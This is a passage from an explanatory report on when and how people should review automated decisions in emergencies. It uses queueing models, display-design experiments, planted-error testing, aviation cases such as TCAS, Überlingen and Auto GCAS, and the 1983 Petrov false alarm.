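The Surviving Sepsis Campaign (2026), which publishes international treatment guidelines, sets time limits that fit the model. For patients with possible septic shock or probable sepsis, it recommends antibiotics immediately, ideally within an hour. If sepsis is only possible and there is no shock, it suggests a rapid investigation, followed by antibiotics within three hours if the concern remains. These patients are more likely not to need the drug, which means a higher p, and they probably lose less by waiting, which means a lower c. Both justify a longer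 review. But the campaign rates the certainty of the evidence for these time limits as "very low".

*The Japanese Clinical Practice Guidelines for Management of Sepsis and Septic Shock* favours giving antibiotics as soon as possible but suggests not setting a target of under an hour. It pooled 11 observational studies and estimated 22 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients when antibiotics were given within an hour, with a 95% confidence interval from 57 fewer deaths to 16 more. One reason it suggests against the target is that staff in a hurry may give strong antibiotics to people who don't need them. None of the 11 studies measured that harm, so the estimate doesn't include W, and its value for c is imprecise.

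The disagreement matters less when a review lasts only minutes. Even if Kumar and colleagues' 7.6% means percentage points, a five-minute check lowers one patient's chance of survival by about 0.6 points. A doctor who doubts a proposed antibiotic usually has time to look at the chart. Whether she can do this for every patient depends on how many are waiting.

### When decisions queue

So far, the reviewer has started on each decision as soon as it appeared, but in a busy control room a decision may have to wait while she finishes earlier ones. Suppose one reviewer receives decisions at random, on average one a minute, and her review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones. A standard result from queueing theory gives the average time from a decision's arrival to the end of its review as 1/(μ − λ), where λ is the average number of decisions that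 arrive per minute and μ is the average number she can review per minute of continuous work.

If her reviews take 30 seconds on average, μ is 2 and the average time from arrival to decision is 1 minute. At 45 seconds it is 3 minutes, and at 50 seconds it is 5. At 60 seconds or more, there is no stable average, and the queue keeps growing as long as calls keep coming at that rate.

Waits are shorter when all reviews take the same time, but the queue still changes the best length. In the drug example, suppose one proposal arrives each minute on average and each review takes exactly 34 seconds. The average time from arrival to decision is then 56 seconds, and B falls from 1.4 to 0.4. The best review length is now about 22 seconds, which gives a B of 0.9. The doctor should stop sooner because each second she spends on one patient also delays the patients waiting behind him.

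When other callers are waiting, checking a non-urgent ranking can also delay help for someone else. The caller with indigestion loses nothing while the dispatcher thinks about his call, but the next caller might be having a stroke.

Reviewing fewer decisions for longer can help. Swaroop and colleagues argue that software should encourage people under time pressure to rely on it when it is probably right and slow them down when it may be wrong. Suppose the drug software can identify a doubtful fifth of its proposals. Of these, 20% are wrong, compared with 1.25% of the rest, so the overall error rate is still 5%. Reviewing the confident proposals isn't worth the delay, but the doubtful ones should get about 65 seconds each. Even with the queue, the average gain over all proposals is about 2.4, compared with 0.9 when the doctor spends 22 seconds on every proposal. She also works less, because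 she reviews only one proposal every five minutes.

This works only if the software's uncertainty estimates are accurate. If it assigns high confidence to its worst mistakes, the doctor will never see them. Average harm is also not enough to determine whether an emergency service should let any decisions through without review on this basis.

### Quantities that are hard to know

An emergency service could estimate p by following up what happened to its callers, although experts may still disagree about which rankings were right. It could estimate f and d(t) by inserting known errors into practice calls and varying the deadline, since a single deadline can't show how the catch rate rises with time. Tatasciore and Loft's experiment used two deadlines, 12 and 25 seconds, but its participants were choosing vehicles. W and R are partly value judgements, since someone has to decide how many unnecessary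 ambulance trips are as bad as one missed heart attack.

Rough estimates may be good enough to set the length of a review. If τ is 20 seconds, getting p, W or c wrong by a factor of two changes the best time by only about 14 seconds. The decision whether to review at all can be much more sensitive to errors in the estimates. In the drug example, a review is worthwhile only if at least about 2.3% of the proposals are wrong, and a hospital might not be able to tell whether its software's error rate is 2% or 3%.

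The model also assumes that f and D don't depend on how long the review lasts or how rare errors are. But a deadline can change how readily people accept advice, and reviewers who almost never see a mistake have less reason to look for one. If D falls as the software improves, the check will stop being worthwhile sooner than the formula predicts. W may not be constant either, because a mistake that the doctor catches after a minute may already have delayed the right treatment by a minute.

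Irreversible harm is a more basic difficulty. The formula can give a death a very large W, but it still treats one death as equal to enough small delays. Some people would reject that trade, particularly if the death resulted from sending armed police to the wrong house. Sheridan and Parasuraman also discuss criteria other than expected value. One possible rule is to choose the option with the least bad worst outcome, but this doesn't settle the drug example, because a patient can die from the wrong drug or from waiting for the right one. The model also omits the option of acting now and correcting the decision later, because it only compares reviewing first with never reviewing. A dispatcher could use that option by calling back an ambulance, but a doctor who has given an injection can't take it back.

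In the model, evidence also arrives steadily, but in an emergency it often arrives all at once. If the dispatcher asks whether the pain has spread to the man's arm, she may learn nothing until the answer comes 15 seconds later. Stopping after 10 seconds would then be the worst choice, because he would have waited without any benefit. She should either wait for the answer or not ask. Waiting can also produce information that nobody asked for, such as a caller mentioning that the patient has just collapsed.

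## How can the check be designed and tested for short deadlines?

A dispatcher who has time for only one question should ask about the fact most likely to change her decision. Her screen can help her choose the question, but only if she can read the screen quickly. If she spends five seconds of a 30-second hold reading and fifteen asking a question and getting the answer, she has ten seconds left to decide and press a key.

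### What to show first

At four words a second, five seconds is enough for about 20 words. For the 90-year-old woman whose age the call-taker typed as 9, they could be:

*Non-urgent: 40 points, urgent from 50. Age 9 lowered the score (play caller's answer). Fainting: not asked. Urgent if she fainted.*

This leaves out chest pain and breathlessness because they raised the score, and the danger here is a score that is too low. The age appears beside its source, so a supervisor who never heard the call can check it in a few seconds. The source has to be the recording, not the software's transcript. When the speech recognition missed the mention of the man's heavy arm, the transcript and the list of inputs matched, but both were incomplete.

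Software can catch some bad data before anyone reads the screen. For example, it can reject a heart rate of zero, but not a mistaken age of 9, because some calls are about nine-year-olds.

The line about fainting is there because people easily overlook what is missing. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested replacements. In a quarter of the meals, it failed to recognise the ingredient people were supposed to replace, which they could have noticed by comparing the list with the photograph. On these meals, people without advice chose the right ingredient 49% of the time, but people who immediately saw the list and suggestions did so only 8% of the time. The wrong suggestions probably caused much of this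 drop, but seeing the incomplete list didn't prevent it.

The last line of the screen, *urgent if she fainted*, gives the dispatcher a question to ask. One such line is enough, because the dispatcher won't have time to ask about five facts. But the line can mislead her if the software doesn't consider the decisive fact. She may ask about fainting, hear "no" and approve the ranking with more confidence than before.

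A short display may also be safer than a full account of the software's reasoning. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019) reports three experiments with licensed crews in a nuclear power plant simulator. Displays of the automation's activities helped the crews when the automation ran individual components, such as controllers. The third experiment, in which the automation carried out whole procedures, didn't reproduce the benefit. The crews were running a plant rather than approving decisions, but the result is a reason to test long explanations separately from short ones.

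### When to show the advice

A designer can also hold back the advice until the reviewer has done some thinking. Psychologists call this cognitive forcing, which means interrupting a quick decision to make the person think about it. Medical examples include checklists and a compulsory pause before a diagnosis.

Buçinca and colleagues tested three versions with the meals. In one, people had to click a button to see the AI's suggestion and explanation. In another, they gave their own answer first and could then change it. In the third, they waited 30 seconds while a message claimed that the AI was processing the image. The analysis covered 199 people recruited online, who had no deadline.

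| | No advice | Advice shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient to replace, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient to replace when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | n/a | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance, but people still did much worse on the meals where the AI was wrong than they would have without advice. It also didn't improve their accuracy over all the meals. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of them, the figures imply that when its advice was correct, people chose the right ingredient about 72% of the time if the advice appeared immediately and about 67% with cognitive forcing. They probably relied less on good advice as well as bad.

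The participants who liked and trusted a design most tended to do worst when the AI was wrong, so staff satisfaction is a poor guide to whether a check works. The benefit was also larger for people who enjoy demanding mental work. When the AI was wrong, their share of completely correct answers, which had to include the best replacement, rose from 2% to 11%. Among the other participants it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance.

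The 30-second wait would use up the dispatcher's entire hold, and Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between it and the two quicker versions. In the drug example from the review-time model, 30 extra seconds would be worthwhile only if they raised the catch rate by at least 29 percentage points, whereas over-reliance in the meal task fell by 16 points. Asking for the reviewer's own answer first adds less time. Under time pressure, Swaroop and colleagues' participants took 14 seconds longer this way than when they saw the advice first. In the drug example, that delay would be worthwhile only if it raised the catch rate by about 13 points.

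A dispatcher could avoid most of this delay by entering her own ranking during the call, before the software's appears. This would take one keystroke. She should enter it after the main questions, because the trauma clinicians seldom reconsidered their early answers and she may not either.

Miller would go further and withhold the recommendation altogether. Miller's "evaluative AI" presents evidence for and against each option and leaves the choice to the person. The dispatcher would see reasons to send an ambulance and reasons not to. She could no longer follow a wrong recommendation, but she would have to weigh the evidence herself. Miller recommends this approach for infrequent decisions where people have time to explore the options, which rules out most calls to a busy control room.

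### Organising information as it arrives

Before software has any advice to give, it can help by keeping track of what people have said. Mastrianni and colleagues designed their trauma display to do this after interviewing nine emergency doctors. They tried a layout that separated the evidence for and against a treatment, but six of the doctors preferred layouts that highlighted abnormal values and changes over time. The final display also coloured vital signs that had changed and left out injuries irrelevant to the two treatments.

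Clinicians who used the display said that spoken findings were hard to keep in mind and that the display let them check their reasoning. When they had the display but no recommendation, 65% of the final answers they gave after the recording ended were right, compared with 55% of those they gave while it was still playing. Without any support, accuracy was about the same either way (55% and 56%). This suggests that the completed display helped people who took time to look at it. However, the clinicians chose when to answer, and the display's overall benefit could be due to chance.

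Such a display would take little of a dispatcher's time because she could use it during the call, but it could also distort what she notices. One of the surgeons warned that it might emphasise the wrong finding or play down something that nobody had mentioned. The experiment can't show how serious this risk is, because the researchers planted errors only in the recommendations.

It's also difficult to decide when to add a recommendation to the findings. Waiting for more information makes the recommendation more likely to be right, but by then many clinicians will already have decided, so it may no longer change what the team does.

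### Sending only some decisions to a person

With selective review, a person sees only some of the decisions. The drug software in the queueing example chose those decisions by uncertainty, but the choice can also depend on how severe a mistake would be and how much of the harm a later correction could undo. Here are three invented decisions, with harm measured on the scale where a death is 100 units.

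| Proposed decision | Chance it is wrong | Harm if wrong | Share of harm that can't be undone | Harm a perfect review would prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulance for a suspected cardiac arrest | 30% | 5 | 40% | 0.6 |
| Non-urgent ranking | 2% | 40 | 90% | 0.7 |
| Armed police to an address | 5% | 60 | 80% | 2.4 |

A system that selected decisions for review by uncertainty alone would send the ambulance decision to a reviewer first, although review does the least good there. The review would also delay help for the 70% of patients who are in cardiac arrest. If each second of delay does 0.05 units of harm to each of them, even a perfect review would do more harm than good if it took longer than 17 seconds.

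Selective review can miss errors that the software is confident about. Suppose the software ranks 1,000 calls as non-urgent, 50 of them wrongly, and sends the 200 it is least sure about to a dispatcher. Those 200 calls include 40 of the 50 errors, and she catches 32. She catches 80% of the errors sent to her, but the whole system catches only 64%, because nobody reviewed the other 10.

Those 10 may be the ones that most need a person. Software estimates its uncertainty from the inputs it has, so a fact it never received can't raise that estimate. It gave the man with the heavy arm a 12% chance of being urgent without the words lost on the crackling line. A selection rule should therefore include warning signs that don't depend on the score, such as a poor line, an empty field or a different ranking by the dispatcher.

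The service can also send reviewers a random sample of the confident decisions, but this finds problems slowly. In the example, 1.25% of the 800 confident rankings are wrong, so a reviewer would have to examine 239 to have a 95% chance of encountering an error. If she sees one in twenty of the confident rankings, the service will make about 6,000 non-urgent rankings before she has examined that many.

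Showing reviewers the software's confidence has been less useful than one might expect. In an experiment with the vehicle task, Tatasciore and colleagues told some participants how confident the aid was in its advice, but this didn't help them use the aid more accurately. Buçinca and colleagues also tested a version that displayed the AI's confidence when it was unsure, and this version did no better than the ordinary explanation.

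### Letting reviewers choose how much to see

Another way to save reading time is to show a short explanation and let the reviewer open a longer one. Reviewers who ask for details might also read them more carefully. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this idea, which they call adaptable transparency, in two experiments with 73 and 88 students. Participants had up to 24 or 30 seconds to choose a vehicle, and the aid's advice was wrong 20% of the time.

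Participants chose the detailed display on only 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second, although it appeared at once and didn't clutter the screen. In the second experiment, 21 people never opened it and 12 always did. Having the choice didn't make participants any better at telling right advice from wrong than a fixed display did, whether that display showed little detail or a lot. Having the choice also increased their workload in the first experiment.

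Participants opened the details more often when a mission looked difficult, but no more often when a mistake would cost them more money. That would be a problem in dispatch, where a call can look easy even when an error would be dangerous. For example, a dispatcher has little reason to ask for a longer explanation when a man with heartburn can talk in full sentences. If a line in the explanation could prevent a missed heart attack, the screen should show it without a click.

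### Rules and practice before the emergency

An emergency service can decide before any call that certain facts, such as a child fainting during exercise, always override a non-urgent ranking. The dispatcher then only has to recognise the fact, without weighing it against everything else on the screen. Such a rule takes almost no time to apply, but it covers only the dangers the service foresaw.

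The service also has to decide who may reject a recommendation and what happens when time runs out. Mastrianni and colleagues found that clinicians worried about legal consequences if they ignored the software's advice. One junior surgeon expected to be more afraid of contradicting it in a real emergency, assuming that its training reflected the best standard. The researchers recommend clear policies on responsibility and liability. Dispatchers have one less reason to approve a ranking if they know they can reject it immediately and explain why later.

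Teaching people about biases is probably not enough. Buçinca and colleagues cite medical research in which making doctors think at the moment of decision improved diagnosis more than educating them beforehand. Reviewers may also need practice with an explanation before it helps them. In the second experiment on adaptable transparency, people with the simple and detailed displays judged the advice equally well in their first 50 missions, but those with the detailed display did better in the last 50 of 150. A service that tests a new explanation only on the first day could wrongly conclude that it doesn't help.

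### Planting wrong decisions

A service can measure the catch rate by giving reviewers decisions it knows are wrong. Airports have long done something similar with threat image projection, in which an X-ray machine adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) explains that a message appears when the screener detects the projected threat, fails to detect it in time or raises an alarm when nothing was projected. After finding a projected threat, the screener inspects the bag again with the picture removed.

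In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years, along with 1,184 covert tests in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through. Screeners who found more projected threats also found more real ones. But they scored higher on projected threats than on the covert tests, where they found 79% of the items. A screener who detects 90% of projected threats will therefore probably miss more than 10% of real ones.

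One likely reason is that some projections are too easy. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked screeners to look for visual flaws that could give a projection away. Buser and colleagues report that the screeners considered about a third of the images unrealistic. Familiarity may also have inflated the scores, since the same images can reappear for years. A dispatch service would have a similar problem if every error it planted were an absurd age.

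Planted errors can also change the behaviour they are supposed to measure. People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, and Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, found that planting extra targets reduces this effect. They had students search for letters on a screen. In one experiment, the students found 68.0% of the rare targets without extra targets and 75.6% with them, and false alarms did not increase. In another experiment, which had two kinds of target, planting only one kind did not help students find the other. An emergency service should therefore plant wrong inputs, wrong inferences, unsuitable rules and missing facts, and should expect a higher catch rate in a test full of errors than on an ordinary shift.

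Buser and colleagues couldn't calculate a wrong-rejection rate from the airport data, which is a serious gap. The system recorded only totals for alarms on bags without a projection, and many of those alarms concerned harmless problems such as large bottles of liquid. Monichetti and Snyder's *Test and Evaluation Plan* (2000), written for the US aviation authority, had already proposed counting false alarms and correct rejections as well as hits and misses.

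Emergency services can't copy the airports exactly. If a service plants a wrong ranking on a real call and the dispatcher approves it, the system has to block it immediately, and the patient may still lose a few seconds. Recorded practice calls avoid this danger, although they take staff away from real callers. They are also better for testing short deadlines, because the service can safely vary the time limit.

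In such a test, some dispatchers would get the ranking with an explanation and others the same ranking without one, under the same deadline. The service should record when each line appeared, when the dispatcher answered and whether the answer was correct. Mastrianni and colleagues used such times to find that clinicians had often answered before the recommendation appeared. The test should also include correct rankings with a flaw in the explanation. Tatasciore and colleagues did this on 10% of the missions with correct advice, so that participants couldn't simply reject the advice whenever they noticed a mistake in the display.

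### How many planted errors are enough?

Suppose dispatchers catch all 30 planted errors in a test. That sounds like proof of a reliable check, but if they miss a share m of such errors in the long run, the chance of catching 30 in a row is (1 − m)³⁰. This chance is 5% when

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 0.095

The one-sided upper 95% limit for the miss rate is therefore 9.5%. If 50 of every 1,000 rankings are wrong, a miss rate that high would leave about 5 urgent callers waiting for a nurse. The upper limit rises to 11.6% with a two-sided 95% interval, and one miss among the 30 would raise the one-sided limit to 14.9%.

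Catching all of 59 planted errors would bring the one-sided 95% upper limit on the miss rate below 5%, and catching all of 299 would bring it below 1%. These figures assume that the errors are independent tests of the same ability, so catching thirty mistyped ages would show very little about whether a dispatcher would notice a missing symptom.

The service also needs to include enough right decisions in the test. In the drug example, wrongly rejecting 3% of right proposals cancelled the whole benefit of the review. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3%, a doctor would have to review 99 right proposals without rejecting any.

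Comparing two displays requires even more cases. If an explanation raises the catch rate from 60% to 75%, a test needs about 150 planted errors with the explanation and 150 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. With 30 of each, the chance is only about one in four. A small trial could easily lead a service to discard an explanation that would have helped people catch 15 more of every 100 wrong decisions.

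Scoring individual dispatchers is harder because the test has to distinguish ability from luck. Buser and colleagues measured this by reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. They needed roughly 100 projected threats per screener for a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication. They recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 when a score affects someone's job, and reaching 0.8 took an average of 214 threats. The airport added a threat to 2.9% of bags, so a screener had to inspect about 3,400 bags to see 100 threats. At that rate, a dispatcher who reviewed 50 rankings a shift would need almost 70 shifts to see 100 planted errors.

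## When should a system act without waiting for a reviewer?

A check that does well in every test can still be too slow for an emergency. In the review-time model, a system should act immediately when even the best review would do more harm than good. This is most likely when harm would occur within seconds and the system is rarely wrong.

A system should act without waiting for a reviewer only if the people responsible for it have measured how often it is wrong. This is easier if the system has one narrow task, because it then has to handle fewer kinds of situation. It also matters whether anyone can undo the action. A dispatcher can recall an ambulance, but if an air-defence system such as Patriot shoots down an aircraft by mistake, nobody can reverse it.

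Developers can measure a system's reliability before it controls anything. According to a booklet by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, Piedmont Airlines flew an early version of the collision-avoidance system TCAS for about 900 hours in 1982, with displays the pilots couldn't see. The recordings showed how often it would have intervened and whether its advice was suitable. Pilots couldn't act on its advice until a second trial five years later. A dispatch service could let its software rank calls without showing dispatchers the results. If the software ranked 3,000 calls without a harmful mistake, the upper 95% confidence limit on its rate of such mistakes would be about 0.1%, provided later calls resembled those.

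### Five seconds to follow TCAS

TCAS works independently of air traffic control. It contacts the radio transponders of nearby aircraft and divides the distance to each one by its closing speed to estimate the time until they meet. If another aircraft is 7 nautical miles away and the gap is closing by 0.2 nautical miles a second, that time is 35 seconds.

At normal cruising heights, the collision avoidance system TCAS announces "traffic, traffic" about 48 seconds before the closest approach, which gives pilots time to look for the other aircraft. About 35 seconds before the closest approach, it gives an instruction such as "climb, climb", known as a resolution advisory. Near the ground, this instruction may come only 15 seconds before. The FAA expects pilots to start the manoeuvre within 5 seconds, or within 2.5 seconds if TCAS later strengthens or reverses the instruction.

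Pilots must follow a TCAS advisory even if a controller tells them to do something else, partly because most controllers can't tell what TCAS has advised until a pilot reports it. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units also coordinate by data link so that one crew climbs and the other descends. Inagaki (2005), in *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines*, points out how risky this makes it to manoeuvre against the advisory. The FAA allows exceptions when the manoeuvre TCAS advises would endanger the flight, or when the crew can definitely see the other aircraft and keep clear of it.

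Five seconds leaves little time for an explanation. Pritchett and Fleming (2013), in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, found that changing the traffic display, which shows where other aircraft are, had no significant effect on whether pilots complied, but a training programme helped. Pilots can learn in a classroom how TCAS chooses its advice, so they don't have to work it out in the air.

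### The Überlingen collision

On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet, both equipped with TCAS, collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people aboard the two planes. The times below come from the BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official German account.

| Time (UTC) | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS announces traffic | TCAS announces traffic |
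| 21:34:49 | The controller begins telling the crew to descend | |
| 21:34:56 | The crew starts to descend as TCAS advises "climb" | TCAS advises "descend", and the crew complies about two seconds later |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the instruction | |
| 21:35:10 | | TCAS advises a faster descent |
| 21:35:19 | | The crew reports its TCAS descent to the controller |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS advises a faster climb | |
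| 21:35:32 | Collision | Collision |

The Tupolev's crew had been discussing the other aircraft on their display for more than a minute and a half before the first alert. When TCAS advised a climb, the copilot pointed this out, but the instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The crew noticed the contradiction and followed the controller. The controller, who didn't know about either advisory, then gave them the wrong direction for the other aircraft.

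The crash showed that rejecting an automated instruction isn't necessarily safe, because someone else may already be following the other half of the plan. The most useful explanation for the Tupolev's crew would have been the single line "other aircraft told to descend."

The crew's decision was only one cause. The BFU also found the controller noticed the danger too late. He was working alone while a colleague rested, a practice his company had tolerated for years. The rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. TCAS also kept advising the Tupolev to climb while it was descending. A later version can reverse its advice in more situations of this kind.

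Pilots still often fail to follow advisories from TCAS, the aircraft collision avoidance system. In *What's Going On Up There?*, Drozdowski and Michalski used radar data covering nine million flight hours and classed only 38% of advisories as followed. In 58% of cases, pilots did not follow the advisory or flew in the opposite direction. Their responses were better after 12 seconds, but almost a third were still incorrect. But FlightGlobal reports that Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation that ran the study, didn't consider the study well suited to determining whether safety had suffered.

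Pilots themselves report fewer failures to comply. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA not followed* summarises a survey of 3,800 pilots, who reported not following 15% of advisories, most often because they could see the other aircraft. Some may have believed they were complying when they responded too slowly or too weakly.

Pritchett and Fleming had mixed results when they let the autopilot carry out the advice. Full compliance became more common overall, but compliance was much worse when the aircraft had to climb through the other aircraft's altitude.

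### When the aircraft pulls up by itself

In 2014, the US Air Force began equipping its F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which can take over the controls. *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives* (Doby, 2014) explains that the system compares the aircraft's position and velocity with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up.

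Six earlier manual warning systems had not changed the F-16's accident rate, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Pilots ignored or switched off warnings that came too early, and an unconscious pilot couldn't respond to any warning. The US Air Force's Air Combat Command describes a student who passed out during a turn of more than 8 G and was less than four seconds from death when the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) recovered the aircraft.

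A conscious pilot can overrule Auto GCAS. Inagaki notes that the system gives a warning first and doesn't intervene if the pilot pulls up hard enough, and the pilot can also override a recovery that has started. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* explains that the designers considered it more important to prevent nuisance warnings than to recover the aircraft. Nuisance warnings can lead pilots to switch the system off, which leaves them without its protection.

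The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, and claims that it can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths in ground collisions. *Auto GCAS*, a page by the aircraft's manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Both organisations are describing their own product, and their counts don't include the times the system pulled up unnecessarily.

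Auto GCAS has an easier task than TCAS in one respect, because it avoids the ground rather than other aircraft, which may manoeuvre or follow a controller's instructions. A needless pull-up usually does little damage, although it could be dangerous in combat.

Pilots can also approve a narrow automatic action in advance. In 1995, the crew of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, pulled up after a ground warning but forgot to retract the speed brakes, and the aircraft hit a mountain. Inagaki argues that the aircraft should have retracted them automatically, since it is almost impossible to imagine a pilot wanting speed brakes and maximum thrust at once. He adds a level 6.5 to the automation scale, at which a system announces what it is about to do and does it immediately. This very short explanation is meant to keep the crew from getting confused and working against the system.

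### Who should decide on a rejected take-off?

The right person or machine to decide can change within seconds. If an engine fails while an airliner is accelerating along the runway, the pilot should usually stop if the plane is below a speed called V1, and otherwise take off and then make an emergency landing. V1 is calculated for each take-off from factors such as the aircraft's weight and the length of the runway.

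During takeoff, a pilot has only one or two seconds to recognise an alert, work out what has happened, decide whether to stop, and begin slowing down. The alert may be false, and a burst tyre or a bird strike can feel like an engine failure. Suppose V1, the highest speed at which the pilot can begin braking and still stop on the runway, is 140 knots, and the aircraft gains 4 knots a second. A pilot who hesitates for two seconds at 100 knots can still stop safely. If the hesitation begins at 138 knots, braking starts at 146 knots, and the aircraft has about 9% more energy to lose than at V1.

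Inagaki built a probability model of this decision that includes false alerts, misunderstandings, hesitation and the losses from wrong or late decisions. He compared the expected losses after an engine-failure alert and concluded that the pilot should decide when the speed is far below V1, but the computer should decide when the aircraft is almost at V1 and the pilot might hesitate, unsure whether the engine has failed. Between these speeds, who should decide depends on the situation.

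As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose a wrong decision causes a loss of 100 units. The computer is wrong 5% of the time, so its average loss is 5. The pilot is wrong only 2% of the time but hesitates in 10% of cases. Far below V1, hesitating causes no loss, so his average loss is 2 and he should decide. Close to V1, suppose hesitating also causes a loss of 100. His average loss is then 11.8, with 10 from hesitation and 1.8 from wrong decisions in the other 90% of cases, so the computer should decide even though it is wrong more often.

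A better display helps but may not be enough. The message "Engine failure" gives the pilot a reason, but he still has to decide from his speed whether to stop or go, and some pilots get this wrong. Inagaki suggested displaying "Go" or "Abort" as well. But in experiments with Takae and Moray, improving the display alone didn't make decisions as accurate as letting authority pass between pilot and computer. Itoh, Inagaki and Moray (1999) caution in *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety* that people won't necessarily accept such an arrangement.

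### When the deadline passes

A dispatcher has more time than a pilot near V1, but she may still not finish her review, so the system needs a default.

| Default | If the software ranked the call as a cardiac arrest | If the software ranked chest pain as non-urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Act | An ambulance leaves | The call joins the two-hour callback queue |
| Do nothing | No ambulance leaves | The call stays unranked |
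| Take a smaller, reversible step | The nearest ambulance sets off, and the dispatcher can recall it | A nurse rings back within five minutes |
| Pass the case on | A second dispatcher starts a review | A second dispatcher starts a review |

For the cardiac arrest, the ambulance should leave, since someone can recall it. For the chest pain, acting is the worst default. With a veto window on non-urgent rankings, a man with a heart attack could end up in the queue just because the dispatcher was busy. Leaving the call unranked is safer, but only if it stays visible to someone who will deal with it.

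The quick callback limits the harm and takes a moderate amount of nurses' time. If 5% of these rankings are wrong and each callback takes four minutes, nurses spend 80 minutes on average for every wrong ranking they reach. Passing the case on is less cautious than it sounds, because the second dispatcher has to start reading from the beginning. If the first ran out of time because the control room was busy, the second probably has other calls waiting too.

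A smaller step can also let a reviewer check the decision while responders travel. If software proposes sending armed police, officers could drive towards the address and wait nearby while the reviewer replays the call or rings the house. The reviewer can then take several minutes without delaying their arrival much.

### Acting first and reviewing afterwards

Automated systems that contain cyberattacks can act before a person reviews the decision. Suppose a hospital's security software detects that a laptop is encrypting 100 files a second on a shared drive, as it would if infected with ransomware, which criminals use to lock files and demand payment. The software immediately disconnects the laptop from the network and alerts an analyst, who needs five minutes to investigate. If the software waited for her approval, the laptop could encrypt another 30,000 files. If the alarm is false, the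 laptop's user loses network access for five minutes.

Even if nine alarms in ten are false, the hospital loses 45 minutes of laptop use for each attack it stops. Disconnecting a computer that nurses need to give drugs could do far more harm, so the hospital should exclude such machines from automatic disconnection or require approval for them. A vendor's count of attacks stopped leaves out the working computers that the product cut off, so it is not enough to judge the product.

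The analyst still has to decide whether to reconnect the laptop, and an explanation is much more useful to her now because she has time to compare the stated reason with the laptop's own records. But the software has to record the inputs and the rule that triggered the action when it acts, because a rationale that a language model writes afterwards may not reflect why the software acted.

Later review can also improve future decisions. Investigators studying flights found that some pilots responded to the TCAS instruction "adjust vertical speed, adjust" by climbing or descending faster instead of more slowly. According to the FAA, the newer version of TCAS replaces that instruction with "level off, level off".

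### The last chance to catch an error

Even with a good system, acting immediately removes the last chance for a person to catch a rare mistake. The safety studies that the FAA describes predicted that TCAS would cause some near-collisions, even though it would reduce the total number by more than 90%. A pilot who received an instruction that led to one of these near-collisions might have been safer ignoring it.

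But a review that is too short to catch the mistake doesn't provide that chance either. In the drug example, a six-second review catches only 4% of wrong proposals. If the software is wrong once in 10,000 proposals, doctors would have to review 250,000 proposals to catch one error. At the rate of deaths from delay in that example, about 750 patients would die.

This is a good argument against a token review, but it doesn't prove that the system should act. If the action is irreversible and nobody has measured the error rate, a hospital may do better to leave the decision to its doctors from the start.

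The calculation also assumes that errors occur one at a time. A faulty software update could make every proposal wrong, and a doctor who would miss one bad proposal in a six-second review might well notice ten in a row. To catch this kind of failure, the hospital needs someone who watches the results and can switch the system off, which doesn't require delaying every patient's treatment.

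## What has happened when people checked automated emergency decisions?

Well-known real emergencies can't be used to estimate how often people catch automated errors, because the errors aren't planted as they are in an experiment, and the cases that become famous tend to be those that ended very well or very badly. They do show what information people had when they decided, which was often less than an experiment would have given them.

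### The Soviet missile warning of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, then reported four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer in a bunker south of Moscow. By his account, the computer gave the warning its highest reliability rating, but operators who examined the satellite's images couldn't see a missile.

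A missile from the United States would have taken about half an hour to arrive, so Petrov had only minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He couldn't launch anything himself, but his assessment would shape what they did. Ground radar couldn't yet confirm or rule out an attack, because real missiles would still have been below the horizon. He reported a false alarm, and no missiles came. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had apparently registered on the satellites as the flames of a launch.

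Petrov couldn't verify the warning, so he considered whether it was plausible. He later said that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and that he didn't trust the new system. Neither reason came from the computer. An explanation such as *infrared signal only, no radar confirmation, sun close to the line of sight* might have made his decision easier. But the designers would have included the sun's position only if they had known that sunlight could look like a launch, and then they would probably have corrected the software.

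The story rests largely on what Petrov told interviewers years later, and he admitted that he hadn't been certain. An officer who called every warning false would also have been right that night, and Petrov's reasoning would have led him to dismiss a real attack with five missiles.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

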